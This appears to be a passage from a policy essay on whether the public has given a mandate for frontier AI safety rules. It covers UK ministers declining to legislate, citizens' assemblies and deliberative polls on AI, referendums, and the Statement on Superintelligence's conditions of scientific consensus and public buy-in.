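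On November 30 Burnham warned that AI systems able to build themselves were bringing the world to a dangerous tipping point. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. He announced no law on frontier AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the agreement would come before any dedicated legislation at home.

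Six days after Burnham's warning, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He said he understood the public's demand for action. But he feared that Britain would lose access to the best models, which companies build first in the United States and later in China (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026).

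Reynolds's worry may be justified, but it isn't new, because most of the companies Labour promised to regulate were already foreign in 2024. The government did keep the promise in the other half of the manifesto's sentence, and Narayan says he is proud to be the minister who banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. A winning party can therefore have an explicit promise, a convention that protects that promise in the Lords, and ministers who call the danger catastrophic, and still not pass the law it promised. Voters who wanted the promise kept can complain at the next election, but only if they care enough about AI to let it affect their vote.

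### What people conclude after discussing AI

A citizens' assembly is a small group of ordinary people, usually chosen partly by lottery, who study an issue and recommend policies. A *deliberative poll* surveys a larger sample before and after its members read briefings, question experts and discuss the issue in small groups. Both methods address the problem that many poll answers are guesses. The report *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, which the Social Science Research Council shared, argues that AI governance will lack legitimacy unless the people it affects help shape it.

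In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. To choose them, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organizers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people filled in a survey. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend. The organizers drew the 40 by a lottery weighted to resemble the region's population in age, sex, education and political views.

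In the survey, 63 percent were concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59 percent were concerned about job losses. Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy. About 40 percent chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, and about 17 percent chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers. (The center reports shares of all answers, which convert to roughly these shares of people.)

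None of the assembly's 20 proposals was specifically about catastrophe. One of its five themes was work, and it proposed a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. It also asked for a federal AI office, a label for human-made work, stronger copyright, an independent body to audit ethical compliance and a task force against cybercrime. The participants came closest to addressing catastrophe in their preamble, where they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its power to make decisions autonomously.

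The participants may have thought a catastrophe unlikely or too big a problem for Switzerland, or they may have heard little about it. The expert talk on the first day covered the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects, and two politicians discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. Participants rated the organizers as very neutral, and nothing suggests that anyone kept the subject out. But people tend to make proposals about what they have just discussed, so an assembly that spent an afternoon on losing control of AI might have reached different conclusions.

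Other events have been even less informative about severe risks. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part in a deliberative poll, with separate control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The Maryland survey's question on testing was about the same kind of AI.

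The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also held a forum with AI companies on AI agents, a topic closer to the question of control. The lab reports that participants were wary of using agents for high-stakes tasks but more open to it if users had to approve the agents' actions. In Edinburgh, 99 people attended a one-day assembly in the spring of 2026, but they were stakeholders, not a random sample of the public. The assembly's recommendations, presented in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, include giving the public a bigger role.

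Discussion seems to make people like AI more. The Swiss participants reported a more favorable view of it at the end, a statistically significant change. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, cites earlier research that found deliberative polls can increase optimism about AI. The paper's own study uses a poll in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States that Stanford ran with Meta, which has an interest in the result.

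This need not discourage supporters of strict rules, because people can come to like a technology more and still want the government to control it. The Swiss assembly proposed a new audit body even though its members had become more favorable to AI. But none of these events had a random sample of the public hear the evidence for and against a catastrophe and then weigh particular rules against their costs.

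### A vote on a law that people can read

An assembly can tell officials what informed people might think, but 40 people can't authorize a law for millions who took no part. In Ireland, politicians combined an assembly with a vote. A citizens' assembly of 99 members and a chair studied the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2017 it recommended letting parliament change the law. The government published an outline of the law it planned before the referendum in May 2018, so voters knew roughly what would follow, unlike the British voters who chose to leave the European Union. The constitutional change passed with 66 percent of the vote.

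No country or US state appears to have held a binding vote on safety rules for frontier AI. The local American votes in November were about data centers. Switzerland could hold such a vote on AI safety rules, because any proposal to amend its constitution goes to a national vote if supporters collect 100,000 signatures within 18 months. About half of US states let citizens put laws on the ballot, but the country has no national referendum. Americans could therefore vote on federal AI rules only by voting for candidates for Congress who promise to pass them.

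In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public should decide the future of AI, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires. But AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about, as Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development*. The poll was for a new organization that Alex Bores founded, and it is easy to choose the public over billionaires. It would be more useful to know how many of these voters would turn out to vote on a testing law.

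Campaigners can raise turnout and support by talking about whatever worries people most. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) favors winning public backing for AI rules by focusing on harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health, and argues that this would create the conditions for successful regulation. That may be good political advice, but the resulting mandate would be for rules on those harms. Someone who wants authority to prevent a catastrophe has to campaign on catastrophic risk as well, even if that loses votes.

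### Making developers ask first

All of this assumes that regulators need the public's support and that developers may go ahead until somebody stops them. The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The prohibition it calls for would reverse this. Developers could not build superintelligence until most scientists agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

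More than 50,000 people had signed when CAIS published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They included five Nobel laureates, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

The first condition puts the burden of proof on developers, as many laws already do. A drug company, for example, has to show a regulator that its product is safe and effective before selling it, but doesn't need a public vote. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, which fits this condition well. The second condition also makes developers responsible for obtaining the public's consent. Even if scientists agreed that developers could control superintelligence, the public could refuse it because they wanted to keep their jobs or didn't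 want machines to run the country. Under the Statement, a trade unionist's reasons for refusing count as much as a programmer's.

There is a good case for requiring public consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Developers now have permission only in the sense that the public hasn't stopped them, and much of the public has barely thought about the question. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complains that nobody building these systems has asked humanity whether it agrees. *The perpetual technological cage*, by another signatory, argues that unless a global consensus supports superintelligence, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. People usually need consent before they put others in serious danger for their own gain, and a company that might cause human extinction is putting everyone in danger. Waiting too long is also the less serious mistake,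 because developers can still go ahead later, while people who lose control of a superintelligent system may not get a second chance.

Waiting can also harm people. Someone with a disease that superintelligence could have cured may die during the prohibition and, like a victim of an AI disaster, would be unable to reverse the decision. Several signatories answer that controllable AI tools built for particular tasks could provide the cures. They may be right about many diseases, but nobody knows how much would be lost without superintelligence.

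A second objection is that the prohibition would be a coercive law and so needs its own mandate, but the Statement sets conditions only for lifting it. In the Future of Life Institute's own US poll, 64 percent thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That is substantial support, but in an AI Policy Institute poll, a majority of likely voters preferred mandatory standards to a broader ban. Pollsters should therefore offer standards as an option before anyone claims that the public has endorsed the prohibition. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, overstated its poll's findings when he said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development, but a person can reject that and still want the United States to develop superintelligence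 first.

"Strong public buy-in" is also hard to measure. The Statement doesn't say what share of the public would be enough, who would ask them or what the question would be. Developers would have the same problems with wording, salience and unstable opinions that regulators face now, and they have far more money to spend on persuasion. If discussion does make people more favorable to AI, buy-in might be easier to get than many signatories expect.

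Laws on nuclear power show how much the details matter. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their high-level waste permanently. Decades later it still hadn't, so the conditional ban worked much like a permanent one. Finnish law requires both the local council and parliament to approve a major nuclear project. The council of Eurajoki agreed in 2000 to host a permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel, and parliament approved it the next year.

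Legislators could define buy-in for superintelligence in a similar way, for example as a vote in Congress after independent evaluators had published their findings. Developers would then have a condition they could meet, and voters could hold someone responsible for the decision. But this would work only within one country. If an American company built superintelligence with the approval of Congress, people in Brazil or Switzerland would share the danger without having had a vote.
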